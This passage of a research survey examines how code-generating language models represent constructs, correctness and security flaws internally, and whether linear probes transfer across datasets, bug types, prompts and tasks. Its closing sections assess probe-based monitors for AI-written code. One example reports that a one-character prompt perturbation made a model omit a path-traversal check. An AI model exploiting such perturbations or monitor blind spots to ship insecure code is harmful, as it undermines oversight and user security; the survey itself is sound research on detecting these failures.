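The ranking of constructs by construct-specific activity was broadly similar across the models, with rank correlations of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust, but this activity peaked at layers 17 to 19 in Qwen and at layers 6 and 7 in DeepSeek. So if summarisation and repair diverged at layer 18 of one code model, researchers would still have to search for the layer where they diverge in another.

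The study also compared seven pairs of equivalent constructs across the two languages, such as Python's `def` and Rust's `fn`. It counted a pair as shared if the shared fraction was above 10 per cent. All seven pairs passed in DeepSeek, where the shared fraction averaged 39 per cent, and six passed in Qwen, where it averaged 20 per cent.

A threshold of 10 per cent is probably too low. In another test, on layer 14 of Qwen, Wilam found that randomly chosen groups of Rust constructs had an average Jaccard index of 0.112. For two sets of equal size, a Jaccard index J corresponds to a shared fraction of 2J / (1 + J), or 0.20 here. Two unrelated Rust constructs in that layer therefore overlap about as much as Qwen's equivalent constructs do across languages. This comparison is rough because it compares one layer with an average over layers, but the evidence of sharing is clearly stronger in DeepSeek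 than in Qwen. The same baseline makes another result more convincing, because nine keywords connected with Rust's type system had an index of 0.535, nearly five times that of the random groups.

Wilam tested whether Qwen uses these units only for Python. Removing them had the expected selective effect for four of the seven constructs reported, a marginal effect for two, and no selective effect for `break`. Removal had no measurable effect on constructs with few units of their own, yet linear probes still recognised constructs in real use with at least 97.6 per cent accuracy at every layer. A construct can therefore seem to have almost no neurons of its own when its representation is spread thinly over many.

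### Shared directions

Christensen and colleagues looked for shared directions instead of shared neurons. They could calculate the change that turns one requested function into another from some programming languages and apply it in a different one. They had chosen models that could still write the program after losing access to the description. In a screen of 26 models, mainly the strongest coders could do this. The same edits did not work in Pythia-6.9B, an older model with little training on code.

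A model fine-tuned on invented functions in Python alone could also use them in languages missing from the fine-tuning data. This is better evidence of reuse than a count of shared neurons, because the model applied in one language what it had learned in another. Steering probably worked somewhat better than it would have with varied wording, since the prompts used to calculate an edit described the function in exactly the same words as the prompt that received it. All of these experiments had the model write code.

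### One head can help and hurt

Studies of a single task can still show what a head contributes in different circumstances. Miller, Rai and Yao (2025), in *Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models in Syntactic Code Completion*, studied how CodeLlama 7B closes brackets. A prompt like `print(str(1` needs two closing brackets, which the model writes as a single token. They built 168 prompts that needed a final token of two, three or four brackets. They traced the answer with the logit lens and measured how much each head favoured the right token over one with a bracket too few.

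A few heads had most of the effect. Two of them, in layers 27 and 30, attended mainly to the innermost function call that was still open, regardless of which token was correct. The head in layer 30 then promoted the right number of brackets. The head in layer 27 always promoted two, which helped when two was correct but hurt when the answer was three or four.

The head in layer 27 does the same thing in all three cases, but this is useful in only one of them. Measuring only which heads were active, or where they attended, would miss this difference. Similarly, a head that copies the comment could help with a summary but lead to a wrong repair if the comment is out of date.

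Miller and colleagues also found that the model resolved harder cases in later layers. With two brackets, the right token typically ranked first in the logit lens from layer 25 of 32, but with three or four it did so only in the final layers. Summarisation and repair might therefore peak at different layers because one is harder, not because they use different mechanisms.

### Why the choice of unit changes the answer

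The same hidden states can look shared or separate depending on how researchers compare them. Suppose a layer has two neurons, with activations of (0.6, 0.4) during summarisation and (0.4, 0.6) during repair. If a neuron counts as active above 0.5, each task uses a different neuron and the overlap is zero. But the cosine similarity of the two vectors is 0.48 / 0.52 ≈ 0.92, so they point in nearly the same direction.

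Conversely, two tasks can use the same attention head but get different outputs from it. For example, a head might output (1, 0) in summarisation, when it copies the comment, and (0, 1) in repair, when it copies the faulty line. The tasks overlap completely in the head they use, but its two outputs are at right angles, so a steering vector taken from one would have no effect along the other.

The best unit to compare therefore depends on the purpose. Someone who plans to delete or retrain a component should compare components, and Li and Subramani's results suggest that removing a whole MLP block to change how a model repairs code would also damage other tasks. Directions are the relevant unit for a probe or a steering vector, and counting shared heads is not a substitute for comparing them.

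The patching study by Abdelsalam and colleagues, which covered predicting a function's output and writing tests for it, comes closest to a direct comparison on the same code. They patched whole hidden states, so the study doesn't show whether the two tasks use the same neurons or attention heads.

A study of summarisation and repair could trace one piece of information through both tasks. For example, researchers could change "largest" to "smallest" in the example function's comment and name, and leave the rest unchanged. A summary that follows the comment should then say "smallest", and a repair should reverse the comparison `v > best`. Because the edit is the same in both tasks, any difference in which attention heads carry it to the answer would come from the instruction or from whether the answer is in English or code. The researchers could separate these two causes by also asking for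 the repair as an English description of the fix.

As with the comment probes, researchers would need to test several wordings of each instruction. They would also need to remove each task's circuit while the model performs the other task. If removing the summary circuit damaged repairs as much as removing the repair circuit did, the two tasks would share the components they depend on, even if their lists of active neurons differed.

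## Do findings about correctness and security carry over from one task to another?

No study appears to have measured whether a correctness or security probe trained on one task still detects the same problem on another. Researchers have tested smaller changes, such as a new benchmark, a different kind of bug, a reworded prompt or another model. The probes usually kept part of their accuracy, but some did no better than chance.

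### Five kinds of transfer

Papers use "transfer" and "generalisation" for several different changes. Suppose a probe has learned to recognise faulty functions like the original `largest`, whose running maximum starts at 0.

| Transfer across | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | The source of the code | Functions from another benchmark |
| Bug types | The fault | A missing security check instead of a wrong starting value |
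| Prompts | The text around the code | An added question about whether the code is correct |
| Models | The model that reads the code | An instruction-tuned version of the same model |
| Tasks | What the model has to do | Writing or repairing the function instead of reviewing it |

A change of task always changes the prompt, but a prompt can change while the task stays the same.

As with the comment probes, it also matters whether researchers apply the old probe in the new setting or train a new one. If only a new probe works, a monitor built in the old setting would miss the problem.

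### Choosing the correct program out of four

Ribeiro and colleagues tested three kinds of transfer for correctness, using four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They gave each model a programming problem together with a finished solution and saved the hidden states. In their most reliable method, the correctness direction v runs from the average state for incorrect programs to the average for correct ones. A new program with state h gets the score

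s = h·v / ‖v‖

Each problem had four candidate programs, one of them correct. The test was whether the correct program scored highest, which would happen 25 per cent of the time by chance.

The incorrect programs used to find the direction were normally failed attempts by a language model. In a second experiment, the researchers instead made one small change to each correct solution, such as replacing a constant. The bug in `largest` is similar, because fixing it changes only the starting value. The table gives the percentage of problems on which the direction picked the correct candidate, averaged over models, prompts and token positions.

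| Where the direction came from | BigCodeBench | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Failed attempts at the same benchmark | 56.7 | 52.8 |
| MBPP+, a set of basic Python problems | 35.2 | 44.4 |
| Problems invented by a language model | 21.5 | 42.6 |
| Correct solutions with one small change, same benchmark | 19.6 | 47.6 |

Switching to a new dataset lowered scores by about 10 points or less on HumanEval, but it could remove the signal altogether on BigCodeBench, whose problems rely on external libraries.

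The last row shows a failure to transfer between kinds of fault. On BigCodeBench, the direction from small changes separated new pairs of the same kind with 83.3 per cent accuracy, but it did worse than chance at choosing among independent attempts. Part of the loss came from reading the wrong layer, but choosing the layer using BigCodeBench's own candidates raised accuracy only to 32.9 per cent, far below 56.7. Rewriting the faulty programs in a different style made almost no difference. A probe that reliably tells the faulty `largest` from its fix might therefore be useless for choosing among four repairs that a model wrote from scratch.

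The results most relevant to a change of task come from varying the prompt. A plain prompt contained only the problem and the program. Another began with an instruction to consider "the amount of correctness" in the code and ended with an unfinished sentence about it. With states averaged over the response on BigCodeBench, a direction found with plain prompts scored 71 to 77 per cent on plain prompts but only 50 to 58 per cent on correctness prompts. A direction found with the correctness prompt scored 65 to 67 per cent on the same prompt. Most of the information was therefore still present, but in a somewhat different direction. The averages may include the words after the code, so this does not prove that the states of the code itself changed.

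A third kind of prompt contained an instruction to write a correct or an incorrect implementation, followed by a program that matched the instruction. The resulting direction scored 69 to 72 per cent on plain prompts, again with averaged states on BigCodeBench. This is some evidence of transfer from writing to reading, but the researchers supplied the programs, and the instruction indicated which ones were correct.

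The choice of model accounted for 51 per cent of the variation in accuracy on HumanEval and 11 per cent on BigCodeBench. Each model had its own direction, so these figures measure how much the method depends on the model, not whether a direction found in one model works in another.

### Predicting success before the code exists

Some probes predict whether a model will succeed before it writes anything. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct 444 problems from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of algorithmic programming. A probe on the model's hidden state at the last prompt token predicted whether the first attempt would pass its tests with an AUC of 0.881. Prompt length alone gave an AUC of 0.657, and the probe still reached 0.842 after Di Cicco removed the linear effect of length from every coordinate of the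 hidden state.

The probe may mostly have detected how difficult the problem was. The benchmark mixes easy, medium and hard problems, the model solved only 40 per cent at the first attempt, and length is a crude measure of difficulty. The probe can't have detected a particular bug, because its input is the same whatever code the model goes on to write. Differences in difficulty don't affect Ribeiro and colleagues' test, because all four candidates are answers to the same question.

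Di Cicco's experiment used one model and one benchmark, so it did not test transfer. It was also meant to show whether a successful repair leaves a recognisable change in the hidden states, but the model fixed only 20 of the 266 tasks it had first failed within four further attempts. That was too few to find a direction among 2,560 coordinates.

Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026) ran a similar experiment on security in *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*, making tiny changes to prompts so that the problem stayed nearly constant. They trained separate probes for each model, programming language and weakness to predict which versions of a prompt would produce code that both worked and was secure. In one case, changing "otherwise," to "otherwiseV" led DeepSeek-Coder to leave out the check that stops an archive from writing files outside its folder.

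The average AUC was 0.753 for flaws in handling input, where the fix usually adds a check, and 0.674 for insecure settings, where the fix usually changes one value, such as the name of an algorithm. Sternfeld and colleagues suggest that a model determines the overall shape of a function before it starts writing, but determines individual values only when it generates them. This is plausible, but they did not run the test they propose as decisive, which is to probe the models during generation. The probes may also have partly predicted whether the code would work at all.

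In *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, Klassert (2026) trained classifiers on the hidden states of four models as they answered problems from LiveCodeBench or BigCodeBench, then applied the classifiers unchanged to the other benchmark. Klassert calls these tests "cross-task", but both tasks consist of writing a program from a description, so this report treats the tests as measuring transfer between datasets.

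| Trained on | Tested on | AUC across the four models |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | LiveCodeBench | 0.86–0.90 |
| BigCodeBench | LiveCodeBench | 0.73–0.82 |
| BigCodeBench | BigCodeBench | 0.64–0.73 |
| LiveCodeBench | BigCodeBench | 0.58–0.65 |

Each figure is the best of six choices of token position, which biases it slightly upward. Even so, part of the signal clearly transfers. Leaving out a whole subject, such as cryptography, when training on BigCodeBench lowered the figures by at most 0.022 on average.

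Difficulty may explain part of this transfer too. For Qwen3-Coder on LiveCodeBench, the classifier reached an AUC of 0.86 from the state at the first token of the answer, compared with 0.90 at the last token of the code, so most of the information it used was available before the model wrote the program.

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders* reports that in Gemma 2 2B, one feature predicted incorrect code with an F1 score of 0.821, while the best feature for correct code reached 0.504. The researchers concluded from this apparent asymmetry that models represent errors as anomalies but have no matching representation of correctness.

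The difference is better explained by how often the model failed. With precision P and recall R,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The model solved 29.9 per cent of the problems. A detector that called every program incorrect would have a precision of 0.701 and a recall of 1, giving an F1 of 0.82. One that called every program correct would have an F1 of 0.46. The error feature therefore did no better than the first detector, and the feature for correct code did slightly better than the second. Both features had an AUC of about 0.6.

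The same calculation weakens the finding that the error feature still predicts errors after instruction tuning. Its F1 in the tuned model was 0.772, but that model failed on 61.6 per cent of the problems, so flagging every program as wrong would score 0.76. A steering direction gives somewhat better evidence of transfer between models, since it fixed 4.04 per cent of failed programs in the base model and 2.93 per cent in the tuned one. In the base model it also broke 14.66 per cent of the correct programs, which amounts to about 28 repairs and 44 new failures per 1,000 problems.

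### Vulnerable functions and their fixes

Wiryadi (2026), in *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, tested transfer to new types of vulnerability and a new dataset at the same time. Wiryadi trained the probes on Python functions with four kinds of weakness, including SQL injection, and on the fixed versions of those functions, then applied them unchanged to real vulnerabilities of other kinds. In 147 cases where the fix altered a single function, the probes scored the vulnerable version above its fix 61 to 67 per cent of the time across five models, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. On types of weakness included in the training data, the figure was 64 to 80 per cent, although that test also included fixes that altered several functions.

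When Wiryadi asked the same models whether each function was vulnerable, they gave the same written verdict for the vulnerable and fixed versions in 72 to 97 per cent of cases. The probabilities behind those verdicts can still be informative. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 for the vulnerable function and 0.7 for the fix, it will normally write "yes" twice, but the probabilities rank the pair correctly. When the models reasoned first, this ranking was right 45 to 58 per cent of the time. The probe did better in every model, but the difference was significant in only one of the five.

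In *REVA*, Lbath and Amini (2026) built a vulnerability detector for C and C++ that combines a probe with information about the surrounding software. The prompt contains the function, a description of how an attacker might reach it, warnings from an analysis tool and details of related code. The probe reads only the code-token states, at four layers, and learns which tokens to weight most heavily. On new functions, half of them vulnerable, the detector was right 58.9 to 60.0 per cent of the time, depending on the model. The same models were 7.4 to 8.7 percentage points less accurate when asked for a verdict.

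The probe also often fails to distinguish a vulnerable function from its fix once its score is converted to a yes-or-no label. In GLM-5.3-Flash, it labelled both versions correctly in 22.3 per cent of pairs, labelled both wrongly in 2.3 per cent, and gave both the same label in the remaining 75 per cent. Some of the repetition in Wiryadi's written verdicts may also come from forcing a continuous score into two categories.

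Removing the function's security context lowered REVA's accuracy by 1.9 points, which was not statistically significant. This suggests that a useful security signal in the code-token states depends little on the surrounding prompt. But the test covered only one model and 480 pairs, so it could have missed a loss of several points. Also, any context placed after the function could not have affected these states.

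Lbath and Amini do not say whether they retrained the probe without the context. They probably did, since some of their other comparisons, such as using a single layer, would have required retraining. If so, the result shows that a probe can still read the information without the context, but not that a probe trained with the context would still work without it. Every version of the prompt was also for vulnerability detection.

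Yu and colleagues found that the prompt had a larger effect. They trained probes on code alone and on the same code preceded by labelled examples of a vulnerability. In three models, the examples raised the probes' accuracy from 66 to 69 per cent, from 68 to 79 per cent and from 75 to 82 per cent. The examples may have helped by indicating which flaw to look for, whereas much of REVA's context describes how the function fits into a larger program.

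The table sorts these results by the kind of transfer they test.

| Study | What changed | Same probe? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ribeiro and colleagues | Dataset | Yes | 56.7% fell to 35.2% and 21.5% on BigCodeBench |
| Ribeiro and colleagues | Kind of fault | Yes | 83.3% on altered copies, 19.6% on independent attempts |
| Ribeiro and colleagues | Prompt | Yes | 71–77% fell to 50–58% |
| Klassert | Dataset | Yes | AUC on LiveCodeBench fell from 0.86–0.90 to 0.73–0.82 |
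| The sparse-autoencoder study | Model, before and after tuning | Yes | Error detection no better than a constant alarm in the base model |
| Wiryadi | Bug type and dataset | Yes | 61–67% of pairs ranked correctly |
| Lbath and Amini | Software projects | Yes | Loss of 1.3 to 2.7 points |
| Lbath and Amini | Prompt | Probably not | Loss of 1.9 points, not significant |
| Yu and colleagues | Prompt | No | Gain of 3 to 11 points |
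| Di Cicco; Sternfeld and colleagues | Nothing | – | Accuracy within one setting only |

### Why can a model recognise a flaw that it has just written?

Models often write vulnerable code and then identify the vulnerability when asked to review it. Blain and Noiseux (2026), in *Broken by Default*, measured this with five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which wrote 250 programs. Blain and Noiseux, who run a security company, used a mathematical solver to look for inputs that would trigger a fault. A typical example is this line of C, which reserves memory for n integers of 4 bytes each:

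`int* buf = malloc(n * sizeof(int));`

If n = 2³⁰ + 1, the size is 2³² + 4 bytes, which wraps around to 4 in 32-bit arithmetic, so the program writes far more data than it has room for. The solver proved a flaw of some kind in 90 programs. Blain and Noiseux gave 89 of these back to the models that had written them, and the models identified 70 as vulnerable. The rate ranged from 12 of 18 for GPT-4o to all 17 for Mistral Large.

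Every program in the review test was vulnerable, so these figures don't show how well the models can tell vulnerable code from secure code, or how often they would flag secure programs. A model that called all code vulnerable would have scored 89 out of 89, and Wiryadi's models often gave the same answer for a function and its fixed version.

Still, false alarms probably don't explain the whole gap. Asking for secure code lowered the share of programs flagged by Blain and Noiseux's tool only from 64.8 to 60.8 per cent. *SecReason* (2026) reports that 13.2 to 35.6 per cent of the working programs from six models failed security tests, and that mentioning security in their written reasoning did not reliably prevent these failures.

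At least three internal explanations fit this behaviour:

- The signal is absent while the model writes. The model works out that a check is missing only when a review instruction leads it to look for one.
- The signal is present but unused. Some hidden state carries the information, but it has too little effect on the next token.
- The signal has a different form. The model represents the flaw along one direction when reviewing and along another when writing.

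*SPLASH* (2026) favours the idea that security knowledge is present but inactive during generation. It runs a model over the same finished program with a security-review instruction and with a style-review instruction, then compares how likely the model is to copy each token. Subtracting one score from the other removes reactions to code quality in general and controls well for the effect of asking for any review. But the method measures output probabilities on finished code, so it can't show what the hidden states contained while the model was writing.

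To make this easier to test, researchers can reproduce the states a model had while writing a program by pasting the program after the request that produced it. Later text can't change earlier states, so the states at the program's tokens are the same apart from rounding error. Writing and reviewing therefore differ in the text before the code and in how much of the code is available, not in who produced it.

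Researchers could place a vulnerable function and its fix after a request to write the function, and again after an instruction to review it. They would train one probe on the model's states in the writing setting and another on its states in the review setting, then test both probes in both settings on new functions. To test whether the model uses what the writing probe detects, they would remove that probe's direction during generation and count how many programs became vulnerable, removing a random direction as a control.

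| Explanation | Review probe on writing states | Writing probe on writing states | Removing the writing probe's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Fails | Fails | No direction to remove |
| Present but unused | Works | Works | Little change in vulnerabilities |
| Different form | Fails | Works | Depends on whether the model uses it |

More than one explanation can be true at once, since a signal could both have a different form and go unused. Even if both probes fail, the information may still be there in a form that a linear probe can't read.

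Probe results also depend on which line the probe is applied to. A check can't be counted as missing while the model could still write it on the next line. *SPLASH* assigns such a flaw to the line after the gap. A probe that finds nothing at the `malloc` line might therefore succeed one line later, even if the model represents the flaw the same way when writing and reviewing code.

A simpler experiment would be to have the model write the code and then review it in the same conversation. The code-token states can't change after the code is written, so a model that finds the flaw must be using the states it computed while writing, without encoding the code differently for review. Later tokens might still have to compute the answer from several of those states, so success would not prove that the model had already marked the code as flawed.

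### What a monitor for generated code can rely on

The safest use of a probe trained on reviewed code is reviewing code, which is how REVA uses its probe. Once a function is complete, a separate model reads it in the same format as the training examples, and the probe returns a score in about one second. This avoids the need for transfer from reviewing to writing, but the probe must still work on the kinds of mistakes that coding agents make, and Wiryadi leaves that test to future work. Ribeiro and colleagues' results are a reason for caution, because their probes' ability to detect a small change in a correct program did not carry over to judging independent attempts.

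Low accuracy also limits what such a monitor can do alone. In GLM-5.3-Flash, REVA flagged about 60 per cent of vulnerable functions and 40 per cent of harmless ones. If 2 functions in 100 were vulnerable, it would flag about 40 of the 100, and only one or two of those would be vulnerable. Using the monitor to rank functions for a more careful check is more realistic than using it to block every function above a fixed score.

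A monitor that reads the hidden states while the model writes has to be tested separately, because the direction and alarm threshold from review prompts may not carry over. It also has to work before the function is finished, and Klassert's classifiers were less accurate when they read a random token instead of one near the end. For Qwen3-Coder, the AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.82 on LiveCodeBench and from 0.68 to 0.58 on BigCodeBench, even though Klassert had trained the classifiers on random positions too.

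Yu and colleagues came closest to using a review-trained probe in this way in their steering experiments, where they used probes trained on finished code to determine when to apply a correction. Their mixed results concern the security of the finished programs and don't show how often the probes were right.

Developers could avoid much of the mismatch by training on code that follows a request to write it. *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* partly does this by placing secure and vulnerable programs where the model's answer would be. But its probes average over the whole answer, so a monitor that had to act before the answer was complete would need training on partial programs. Developers would then have to test the monitor on programs the agent wrote itself, separately for each type of vulnerability, and include secure answers to the same requests to measure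 false alarms.
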